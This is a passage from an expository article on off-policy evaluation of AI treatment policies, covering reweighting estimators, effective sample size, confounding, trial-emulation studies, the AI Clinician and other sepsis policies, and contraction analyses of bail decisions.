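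The doubly robust estimator for sequences, which *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced, also works backwards from the last step. With ρ_t for the ratio π/b at step t alone, the estimate from that step onwards is:

V_t = q(X_t, π) + ρ_t·[R_t + V_{t+1} − q(X_t, D_t)]

The doubly robust estimator, which combines importance sampling with an outcome model, was much more accurate than importance sampling on benchmark problems while remaining unbiased. But it still multiplies the ratios across steps, so a good outcome model reduces the problem of long sequences without removing it. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reported that earlier methods based on importance sampling often did no better than a plain outcome model. Its own estimators, which blend the two approaches, often did better, frequently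 by orders of magnitude.

### How many patients the estimate is worth

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that a reweighted estimate is worth. The usual formula is:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size for the thousand patients is 1,000² / (450 × 1.33² + 80 × 5²), or about 357. This is lower than the 530 matching records because the 80 with a weight of 5 have so much influence on the result. Published figures are not always comparable because Gottesman and colleagues use the same term for the number of records with a weight above zero, which would be 530 here. In studies of sepsis the number can be tiny: 25 of 3,855 patients by their definition, and between 1.0 and 2.1 of 500 by the usual formula for the three alternatives to clinicians' behaviour in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided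 Selection* (2026).

Researchers often report the effective sample size as evidence of how far to trust an estimate. Dutta, Liu and Tang argued in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) that this overinterprets it. The formula is an approximation designed for weighted importance sampling, and even there it is incomplete because it uses the weights but not the outcomes. If 4 of the 80 untreated severe patients had died instead of 40, the effective sample size would still be 357, but the margin of error on the estimated death rate would fall from about ±4.5 percentage points to about ±2.2, treating the split between mild and severe patients as fixed.

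Statisticians had raised this problem before. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) pointed out that the theoretical definition of effective sample size depends on the quantity being averaged, while the usual formula does not. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) traced the approximations used to derive the formula and doubted that it gives a reasonable estimate of the theoretical value.

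Dutta and colleagues also object that effective sample size does not describe estimators that do not use importance sampling. Fitted Q evaluation learns from records that importance sampling would give a weight of zero, so an effective sample size of 2 does not mean that it learned from two patients. Nor would a large effective sample size show that its model was correct. Readers therefore cannot use effective sample size to decide whether a reweighted estimate or a modelled one is more certain.

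They propose comparing confidence intervals instead. Analysts can report an interval's width for any estimator and use simulations, where the true value is known, to check how often the intervals contain it. This is a better common measure, but intervals can be unreliable in small samples, and simulated coverage depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real patients. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) built intervals by refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data. Their coverage approached the promised level as the number of recorded sequences grew, and the paper recommends the method for more than 50 sequences. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method produced much shorter intervals, but these could miss the true value too often in small samples when the two policies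 differed severely. An AI's policy differs this much when it disagrees with experts a great deal.

The effective sample size is still useful for weighted importance sampling, the estimator it was designed for. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) used it to correct that estimator's confidence intervals, which then reached their nominal coverage with up to 60 times fewer records. A very small effective sample size is a good reason to distrust a reweighted estimate, and a sign that the model behind a modelled estimate may be extrapolating.

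### What has to be true

Overlap is the easiest assumption to check. If the doctors had treated all 400 severe patients, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. If they had left four untreated, each of those four would count as 100 patients. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that overlap is necessary only for the actions the evaluated policy would take, in the situations it would lead to. This makes judging a given policy easier than searching for the best one.

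The analyst must also estimate correctly how likely the expert was to choose each action. Counting is enough when there are two kinds of patient, but real records contain dozens of measurements, so a model has to estimate the probabilities. Small errors matter most for rare actions. An action that doctors take 4% of the time has a weight of 25, and if the model estimates 2% instead, the weight doubles to 50. To simplify the problem, analysts often compress a patient's history into a few features, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that this can discard a confounder that the hospital recorded.

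The third assumption, that there is no unmeasured confounding, is the hardest to defend. Suppose the doctors withheld treatment from some severe patients because they could see that these patients were already dying, but did not record this. The 50% death rate among untreated severe patients would then overstate how many of the 320 treated patients would have died without treatment, and reweighting would make the AI's policy look worse than it is. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) states that when an unobserved factor affects the choice of action, the records generally cannot determine the policy's value.

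Sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a number Λ (lambda), which the analyst chooses, to limit how far the truth may depart from the records. For each kind of case and each action, the limit is:

1/Λ ≤ (true probability of an outcome) / (recorded probability of that outcome) ≤ Λ

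Λ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and as Λ grows the limit allows almost any amount of it. At Λ = 1.25, the recorded death rate of 50% among untreated severe patients could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the recorded 4% among untreated mild patients to a true rate from 3.2% to 5%. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the value of treating nobody lies between 17.9% and 27.0%. This range is much narrower than the worst-case bounds of 5.8% to 52.8%, and all of it is above the doctors' 16.0%, so the AI's policy is still worse. At a Λ of about 1.4, the lower end reaches 16.0% and the conclusion no longer holds.

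The right value of Λ cannot be determined from the records, but known confounders give a sense of scale. Leaving severity out of the analysis roughly halved the estimate, from 22.4% to 10.9%. A hidden factor much weaker than severity could still reverse the result. The range also excludes sampling error, which Bennett and colleagues account for with confidence bands around the bounds.

For many decisions in a row, the method must also assume that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step. A patient's frailty, for example, violates this assumption because it does not change every few hours. Bennett and colleagues note that without the assumption, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

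Bennett and Kallus describe an alternative that uses proxies, which are recorded variables that reflect the hidden factor. In their example, teachers choose a curriculum for each student partly by judging the student's personality, which is not recorded in any database. An analyst can sometimes correct for personality without observing it if the data include two suitable proxies. One proxy must have no effect of its own on the result, and the other must be unaffected by the choice of curriculum. These conditions replace the original assumption, but they also need defending. Bennett and Kallus also cite work showing that off-policy evaluation is possible under very general confounding if the probability behind each recorded action is known, as it is when an experimenter randomises treatments but not when doctors choose them.

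### How often such estimates have matched randomised trials

Researchers can check the general approach by estimating a drug's effect from records and comparing the estimate with the result of a randomised trial of the same drug. A randomised trial assigns drugs to patients at random, so hidden differences between patients even out on average.

The largest planned effort is RCT-DUPLICATE, partly funded by the FDA, the American drug regulator. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on 32 trials. For each one, the team translated the trial's entry rules, drugs and outcomes into definitions that fitted American insurance claims. They then matched patients who started one drug with patients who started the other, using each patient's probability of receiving the drug, estimated from more than 100 recorded characteristics.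 Reweighting inverts this same probability. The team registered every protocol before comparing outcomes.

The effects estimated from claims data and from trials had a correlation of 0.82. In 75% of the comparisons, the gap between the two estimates was no larger than chance could explain. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the claims data could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. But the researchers chose trials that seemed suitable for the method, and they decided which imitations counted as close after seeing the results.

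Knowing a trial's result in advance could also influence an analyst's choices. The project therefore predicted the results of seven trials that were still running, six of which have since reported. The table gives the figures from Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*. Each number compares how often an event occurred with one drug and with the alternative, and 1 means no difference.

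| Trial | Records before adjustment | Records after adjustment | Trial result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |
| CAROLINA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) |
| SEPRA | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) |
| GRADE | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) |

The most successful prediction was for SOUL, a trial of a diabetes drug. In the raw records, the drug appeared to nearly halve the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Adjustment removed most of that benefit, and the trial's result almost exactly matched the adjusted figure. Four of the six predictions differed from the trial results by no more than chance could explain, but PRONOUNCE ended early, and its interval is so wide that most predictions would have agreed with it. For GRADE, the records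 showed no difference, but the trial found one.

COBRRA-VTE compared two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. According to EMJ's *Study Proves Safety of Apixaban Over Rivaroxaban*, 3.3% of patients on apixaban had clinically relevant bleeding, compared with 7.1% on rivaroxaban. The prediction from the records understated this difference but correctly identified the safer drug, so it would have been good enough for choosing between the two.

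Agreement is lower in a broader collection of studies. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs, each made up of a trial and an observational study designed to imitate it. The correlation between their results was 0.58, and in 79% of pairs the results differed by no more than chance could explain. For the 62 closest imitations, these figures were 0.83 and 87%. All of the imitations were done after the trial had been published. In cancer research, *Target trial emulation studies in oncology* found agreement in 6 of 10 comparable pairs.

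Studies that were not designed to imitate a trial did worse. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* pooled 29 earlier reviews and found that observational studies and trials gave similar answers on average, with a median ratio of 0.92. Yet 43.2% of individual comparisons showed extreme differences, and in 17.6% the two results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. Average agreement is therefore little help to someone deciding about one AI system, who needs the individual estimate to be right. Wang and colleagues also cite a review of 16 observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies tended to overstate the benefits of treatment markedly.

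Some of these disagreements have causes other than confounding. A trial may take patients off a medicine they were already using, which rarely happens in ordinary care, so the trial and the records measure different effects. Trial results also differ by chance. In two related trials of rivaroxaban, the estimated effect was 0.68 for clots in the legs and 1.12 for clots in the lungs, while the claims data gave 0.75 and 0.67. In other cases, confounding is the likely explanation. The SAVOR-TIMI trial found that a diabetes drug made no difference to cardiovascular events, with a ratio of 1.00, but the claims data gave 0.81. Wang and Schneeweiss suspect that patients who receive an expensive new drug are wealthier than those on a cheap old one, and insurance claims record wealth poorly.

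An AI's policy is usually harder to evaluate than a drug. Most of these drug studies compared two treatments that doctors prescribed often, so overlap was good. An AI may recommend different actions for different patients, change its recommendations every few hours, and differ from the experts mainly in cases where the experts rarely took the action it recommends. However, hospital records contain laboratory results and vital signs that insurance claims lack, which should reduce confounding.

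Wang and Schneeweiss recommend testing a database on a question with a known answer before using it for a new one. An analyst might first reproduce a trial of a blood thinner after hip replacement, then use the same data and methods to study knee replacement, allowing for an error about as large as in the first analysis. A hospital could do the same before using its records to judge an AI's treatment advice. This allowance is right only if the two analyses have similar errors, which Wang and Schneeweiss call an untestable assumption.

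## Sepsis treatment: what off-policy evaluation reported and missed

Sepsis in intensive care has become a standard test case for treatment policies learned from records. Sepsis can lower blood pressure so much that organs fail, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can collect in the tissues and harm organs. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that hospital mortality in septic shock, the most severe form, is over 40%, and that the right balance between the two treatments is still debated. Because doctors disagree, similar patients receive different doses, which gives the records some of the overlap that off-policy evaluation needs.

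### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*. Every four hours it recommends one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. The 25 combinations are called doses here. The lowest level of each treatment is none, and the other four are quartiles of the nonzero amounts that doctors gave.

According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the training data came from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions in Boston. The software splits each stay into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of patients with similar measurements.

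A critique by Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describes the next steps. For each state and dose, Komorowski's team counted how often patients moved to every other state. These frequencies form a simulated intensive-care unit, in which survival for 90 days adds 100 points and death subtracts 100. An algorithm assigns a dose to every state, calculates the average points that would follow, and switches each state to the dose with the highest expected points. It repeats the calculation and switching until no switch helps. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards that follow a series of actions.

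The team did this 500 times and kept the policy with the highest estimated value, which was well above the doctors'. The highest of 500 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so it matters that the team also evaluated the policy on a second database, from Philips.

Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that patients were less likely to survive when the doctor's decision differed from the AI's. On average, these doctors had given more fluid and less vasopressor than the AI advised. According to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, outcomes were worse the further the dose was from the AI's advice.

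### Why matching the advice can look life-saving

The same pattern appears in the thousand patients used earlier to explain reweighting, where the AI advised treating nobody. Patients whose treatment matched that advice were about half as likely to die as the others (10.9% against 21.7%), even though reweighting showed that the advice was worse than the doctors' policy. The death rates differed this way because the patients doctors chose to treat were mainly those who were very ill.

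Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and Aldo Faisal, who both helped develop the AI Clinician, tested this explanation on 19,275 sepsis patients. They trained a policy by similar methods and plotted mortality against the gap between the dose it recommended and the dose the patient received. The graph was U-shaped, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They then drew the same graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both graphs were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three looked the same.

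The way researchers group doses contributes to this. Most patients receive little or nothing and a few receive a great deal, so three of the four non-zero levels lie close to zero on the graph. Unless a policy recommends the top level, the gap between its dose and the doctor's is roughly the dose the doctor gave. The graph then mostly shows that sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often.

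The pattern also differed between the AI Clinician's two databases. Mortality nearly doubled in the Boston data when patients received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI advised, but Jeter and colleagues point out that the same shortfall seemed to make no difference in the Philips data.

### Estimates that could not tell the policies apart

Off-policy evaluation is meant to correct for severity of illness, which the U-shaped graph does not do. Gottesman and colleagues tried it on their learned policy and found problems with the policy before they reached the estimates. As described earlier, the policy tended to withhold treatment from the sickest patients. Its recommendations also depended on the random starting point from which the software sorted patients into 100 groups. When the researchers repeated the sorting with four new starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the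 original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

To estimate the policy's value, they divided the patients at random 50 times, each time learning from 80% and testing on the rest. They discounted points by 5% per four-hour step, so with an average stay of 13 steps and a death rate m, a policy's value is roughly:

V ≈ 0.95¹³ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

The doctors' patients had a death rate of 21%, which gives a value of 30. A policy with no deaths would have a value of about 51. The model built from the records estimated the value of its own policy at up to 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

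Importance sampling did no better. When its weights were not scaled to sum to one, its estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy over the doctors, but its estimates for all the policies were close together and varied widely depending on how the data were split. Weighting without a model removed the learned policy's apparent advantage and made never treating anyone look best.

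This happened because of which records matched. About 25 of the 3,855 test patients matched the learned policy, and they stayed for an average of 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients. The records that matched "never treat" came from patients who had needed neither drug.

The AI Clinician's published results already contained a warning of this kind. Jeter and colleagues noticed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. About two thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, so this policy agreed with their doctors on that drug.

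Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system for 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, 40% of whom died. Their best policy's estimated value implied a death rate of about 30%. But in the case they plotted, the policy recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg. The original AI Clinician may not have given the same advice, because this was a partial re-creation with sicker patients and one-hour blocks, made before the original code was available. Still, it shows that a policy can have a high estimated value and give advice that few doctors would accept.

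They also argue that difficult patients can have little effect on a policy's score if it recommends something different from what their doctors did, because those records then receive almost no weight. Correct weights would prevent this by giving more influence to similar patients who did receive the recommended dose. The objection is strongest when there are few such patients, or when the 750 states do not distinguish difficult patients from healthier ones.

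### When random doses win

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested these doubts systematically. It reported 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records, one for each combination of ten policies, nine performance measures, 13 patient groups, three reward schemes and five random seeds. Some policies were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random or giving everyone the maximum.

One reward system subtracted points at each step according to how ill the patient was, so scores closer to zero were better. The doctors' recorded score was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling estimated a score of −3.84 for random dosing, better than the doctors' score and nearly as good as the best learned policy's −3.79. The doubly robust estimate for giving everyone the maximum dose was −0.19, which would make it far better than the doctors' treatment.

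Luo and colleagues propose using naive policies to check the estimator. If it rates random dosing above trained doctors, the estimator is probably wrong. But an estimator that passes this check with one reward system may still fail it with another. When the reward depended only on survival, the learned policies generally beat the naive ones. For some groups of patients, reinforcement learning also did better than imitating doctors, though these results come from the same kinds of estimate.

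### What the ICU-Sepsis benchmark can support

In 2024 Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas released ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive-care unit built from MIMIC-III by a method based on the AI Clinician's. Researchers can calculate any policy's survival rate exactly within the simulation, without the unstable weights. But to fill in the missing outcomes, the simulator's designers had to decide what happens after a dose that doctors rarely gave.

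The simulation has 713 states and 25 doses, or 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of these appeared more than 20 times in the records, the minimum for estimating what happens next. In the other 87%, doctors rarely or never gave the dose in that state. By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes such a dose has the average effect of the common ones in the same state. Its software also offers a rule under which any patient who receives such a dose dies.

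*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much the results depend on this choice. Under the averaging rule, random dosing has a survival rate of 0.780, almost the same as the doctors' 0.782. Under the death rule, random dosing scores 0.008 and the doctors 0.416. The near tie is weak evidence about random dosing, because the averaging rule turns every rare dose into a mixture of doses that doctors commonly chose.

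Neither score is the true one, but Alif and colleagues use the two rules to construct bounds:

| Policy | Lowest possible survival | Highest if rare doses have no hidden benefit | Highest possible survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common doses | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Learned policy using only common doses | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Same learning method, any dose allowed | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
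| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random doses | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

The death rule gives the lower bound, because no real consequence of a rare dose can be worse than certain death. Assuming instead that every patient who receives a rare dose survives gives the upper bound. The gap between the bounds equals the chance that a patient receives at least one rare dose during the stay, which is 98.9% under random dosing and 47.6% under the doctors' policy, since even doctors often choose a dose that is uncommon for the patient's state. These worst-case bounds are calculated in the same way as those for the 300 disputed patients in the first example, with rare doses in place of disagreements.

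The middle column depends on the assumption that giving a rare dose once, and then continuing with the policy, is on average no better than giving the common doses that the averaging rule uses. Alif and colleagues call this "no hidden benefit". Under this assumption, the averaging rule gives an upper bound. The assumption would hold if rare doses worked like common ones but carried some extra risk of death. The records cannot confirm it, and there is reason to doubt it for the doctors' own policy, because a doctor who chooses an unusual dose may have seen something in the patient that makes it the right one.

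One policy certainly beats another in the simulation if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Without any assumption, the best policy using only common doses, at 0.875, beats the unrestricted learned policy, which cannot exceed 0.838. The restricted learned policy, at 0.803, is certain to beat the unrestricted one only if there is no hidden benefit. No policy is certain to beat the doctors, whose rate could be as high as 0.892.

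Alif and colleagues tested how many such claims hold without the extra assumption by comparing 50 policies on each of 50 simulated sets of records. When at least one of the two policies might use a rare dose, only 6.6% of comparisons were certain. The figure for all comparisons was 53.5%, but nearly all of the certain ones involved two policies that never use rare doses, so the rule for rare doses could not affect them. Without an assumption, the upper bound for the losing policy is calculated as if every patient to whom it gives a rare dose survives, and few other policies can be shown to do better than that.

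Assuming no hidden benefit raises the figure to 46.3%. Most of that gain is fragile, which Alif and colleagues show by relaxing the assumption gradually. Policy 1 beats policy 2 at level κ (kappa) if:

L₁ > U₂ + κ·(M₂ − U₂)

L₁ is the lowest possible survival under policy 1. U₂ is the highest survival under policy 2 if there is no hidden benefit, and M₂ is the highest possible survival under policy 2. At κ = 0 there is no hidden benefit, and at κ = 1 the comparison needs no assumption. At κ = 0.1, only 24.9% of the affected comparisons remain certain. For the unrestricted learned policy in the table, κ = 0.1 means that rare doses raise survival just 0.4 percentage points above the averaging rule.

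The table can also be used to compare the policies with the doctors in the same way. The restricted learned policy leads the doctors by 2.2 points under the averaging rule, but the doctors' rate could be up to 11 points higher than that rule's figure. The claim that the policy beats them therefore fails once κ reaches about 0.2. The same claim for the best policy using common doses is much more robust, failing only at about 0.85. However, an algorithm finds that policy by searching the simulation for the highest score, so the search also exploits any errors in the simulation.

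Such errors are common. Alif and colleagues used a different sepsis simulator, whose true rules are known. When they worked from the true consequences of common doses, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. When they estimated those consequences from simulated records, as any real benchmark must, 10.6% were wrong. Confidence limits that fully allowed for this error were so wide that no comparison remained certain. When they hid patients' diabetes status from the analysis, 43.7% of the certified comparisons were wrong.

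More records would not solve the last problem. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove that, for a single decision, an analyst who merges different patient histories into one record can in general recover a policy's value only if all the merged histories have the same weight. The mild and severe patients in the reweighting example had weights of 1.33 and 5, so if a single state combined them, an analyst could not recover the value of treating nobody from any number of records.

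### Language models as treatment policies

Reweighting is harder to apply to language models, because a written recommendation does not come with the probabilities the method requires. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* solves this by restricting a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to the usual 25 doses. The model, trained to imitate doctors, proposes eight doses at each step, with repeats allowed, and a separate numerical model selects the one with the best predicted result. Another language model writes the explanation only after the dose is fixed, so the explanation cannot influence the choice.

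On a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival, with a small discount for time, the doctors scored 0.667 on 500 held-out patients and the new policy scored 0.881. The difference was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. If stays were equally long under both policies, the difference would mean that deaths fell from 15% to about 4%, a very large effect for a change in doses. The researchers warn against reading the figures as changes in mortality.

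The diagnostics support that warning. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. The researchers also had to cap 47% of the ratios between the policy's probabilities and the doctors'. Fitted Q evaluation also favoured the new policy, but the doubly robust estimate uses the same predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

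Before the selection step, the language model only imitated doctors, yet its doubly robust estimate was −0.108, far below the doctors' 0.667. The interval ran from −0.367 to 1.411, and its upper end is higher than any policy can score. The estimate was this unreliable because small differences between the model and the doctors multiplied over successive decisions.

At a hospital in Beijing, the researchers kept the language model and refitted the numerical parts using 571 local patients. They also blended the policies with the doctors' behaviour to improve overlap. The advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so it could be zero. In Boston, the selected policy scored about as well when the researchers replaced the language model with a small numerical one, so the gain there did not depend on language.

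Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use a language model to define a good result. If survival is the only measure, a quick recovery counts the same as a long, disabling illness. Their model read discharge summaries and graded each patient's course from 1 to 5, and they then trained a treatment policy to favour the better courses. In records of 25,370 stays, the policy was associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, while mortality was similar to that of policies trained on survival. The grades give doctors a fuller description of the policy's goal, but the evidence that the policy would help still comes from associations in past records.

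### When the record reverses cause and effect

All these systems depend on recording the order of events correctly, but four-hour blocks can obscure it. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor, all within one block. The block's summary may show normal pressure alongside the drug, and an algorithm could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them.

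A common remedy, used by the language-model policy above, is to pair each treatment with measurements from the previous block. But this can create the opposite error, as *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) demonstrates with insulin. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar and raises the insulin dose within the same block. The dose then appears to be a response to the earlier measurements, and the high reading that prompted it appears to be its result. This reversal affected more than 70% of such pairs in real intensive-care records, and more when the blocks were longer. The rate for sepsis drugs may differ, though doctors adjust vasopressors just as quickly.

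Testing on the same kind of records does not reveal the fault, because the test data are distorted in the same way as the training data. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* warns that over-optimistic results could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early. It recommends preserving the natural intervals between decisions.

### The case for studying records first

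Gottesman and colleagues still defend this research. They compare dismissing old records to telling a doctor to learn only from personal experience, and consider it unethical to ignore data that could help patients. Faisal, one of the AI Clinician's developers, made a related argument about scale in Imperial College London's announcement. He estimated that an intensive-care doctor sees about 15,000 patients in a career, while the system had learned from nearly 100,000. Learning from more patients reduces chance error, but it does not supply information missing from the records.

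The defence is more persuasive for modest changes to treatment. Gottesman and colleagues suggest comparing the decisions doctors have made and building a tool that "helps clinicians mimic the best doctors at their best moments", rather than expecting software to discover an excellent treatment that no doctor has tried. A policy like this is easier to evaluate because it stays close to existing practice. They also suggest offering several reasonable doses, with a level of confidence in each, and leaving the final choice to the doctor. Offering several doses lets the evaluation use more of the past records.

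Researchers can also use patient records to stop a bad policy before it reaches a patient. This is how they discovered that one policy advised withholding treatment from the sickest patients. In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues allowed an algorithm to decide only whether to intubate, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. Finding a fault like this is a good reason to redesign a policy, but finding none, even alongside a favourable estimate, is at most a reason to test the policy further.

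### From records to the bedside

*From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review of precision medicine in critical care, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, with limited use on current patients.

The AI Clinician's developers have taken some of the intermediate steps. They tested how its suggestions affected doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios. In a separate study, 24 clinicians explained their reasoning about four past cases while using the AI's advice. HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* reports that the clinicians ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it or negotiated with it. Both studies examined how doctors respond to advice, so neither shows what the recommended doses would have done to patients.

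The first hospital study, XP1, ran the software in "shadow mode" (Health Research Authority, *AI Clinician XP1*). Off-duty doctors reviewed the recommendations, and the doctors on duty did not see them. This is a safe way to find technical faults and alarming advice, but the results of doses that patients did not receive remain unknown.

MedPath's registration *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to run the system in real time at the bedside in four London intensive-care units, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would record whether each suggested dose seemed right, whether they would change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose. The study was meant to test feasibility before a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. MedPath lists no results. Another copy of the registration, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study's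 status as unknown and its last update as 28 February 2023, the planned start date.

Even if XP2 had succeeded, it could not have shown that the AI's doses save lives, because it had no randomised comparison group. Clinical Trials Arena reported a randomised trial of another sepsis system, with 66 physicians and 301 patients. That trial tested whether feedback from a language model helped physicians follow an existing treatment protocol, not whether a learned dosing policy was better.

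## Bail and testing decisions: using differences between experts

An expert's records can't show the result of an action that the expert always avoids. But experts disagree, and the result of one expert's unusual choice is evidence about what would have happened in the others' cases. Economists have used this idea most in bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. Many courts assign judges by rota, so over many cases a lenient judge and a strict one see much the same mix of defendants. The lenient judge releases some people the strict one would have jailed, and the court learns how they behave.

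Reweighting also depends on disagreement among experts, but it assumes no unmeasured confounding. Assigning cases to judges by rota allows a weaker assumption, that the assignment is unrelated to details no database records. A judge may notice such a detail, like a worried parent in the courtroom, but strict and lenient judges will then see it equally often.

### How contraction works

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with judges using only outcomes that somebody observed. Suppose a group of lenient judges and a group of stricter ones each hear 100 cases. The lenient judges release 90 defendants, and police later rearrest 18 of them. The stricter judges release 80, and police rearrest 16. The comparison has four steps:

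1. Train the algorithm to predict rearrest, using other cases.
2. Rank the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released by their predicted risk.
3. Detain the riskiest until 80 remain, to match the stricter judges' release rate.
4. Count the rearrests among those 80.

Police had rearrested 6 of the 10 people whom the algorithm detains, so 12 rearrests remain.

| | Detained | Released | Rearrests |
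|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Stricter judges | 20 | 80 | 16 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm | 20 | 80 | 12 |

The stricter judges detained 10 more people than the lenient ones and had 2 fewer rearrests. Detaining 10 people at random from those the lenient judges released would have reduced rearrests by the same number on average, because police rearrested one in five of them. The algorithm's 10 detentions reduced rearrests by 6.

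Every outcome in this calculation is known, because the algorithm releases only defendants whom the lenient judges released. Contraction can therefore work even when the judges saw information that isn't in the data. It mainly assumes that the two groups of judges had similar defendants.

The third row of the table describes lenient judges and the algorithm together, not the algorithm alone. The lenient judges first detain 10 people, perhaps for reasons that no record contains, and the algorithm keeps those decisions and adds further detentions. The comparison is therefore between stricter judges and this combination. It can't be used to evaluate a policy that releases more than 90 people, because nobody knows what the lenient judges' 10 detainees would have done if released.

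Bounds can sometimes settle how the AI alone compares with the stricter judges. Suppose the AI chooses to release 80 of the lenient judges' 100 defendants, including 5 whom the judges detained. Police rearrested 10 of the other 75. Depending on how many of the 5 would have been rearrested, the AI's total is between 10 and 15, which is below the stricter judges' 16. If the AI instead chose all 10 detainees and 70 people who had 9 rearrests among them, its total would be between 9 and 19, so the bounds would not settle the comparison.

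### The New York study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to New York City, using data on more than 750,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race or sex. It predicted whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. In the study's headline results, "crime" means failure to appear.

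Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date. This finding does not depend on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released. But it does not prove that the judges were wrong, because the judges may have had other reasons for releasing these defendants.

For the contraction test, the researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency and started from the cases of the most lenient group. The algorithm could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing only about half as many additional people. The stricter judges' extra detentions came from across the whole range of predicted risk, much like the random draw in the example, rather than simply from the next riskiest defendants.

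The best-known figures come from a separate policy simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These are alternative uses of the same improvement, so a city could not achieve both in full.

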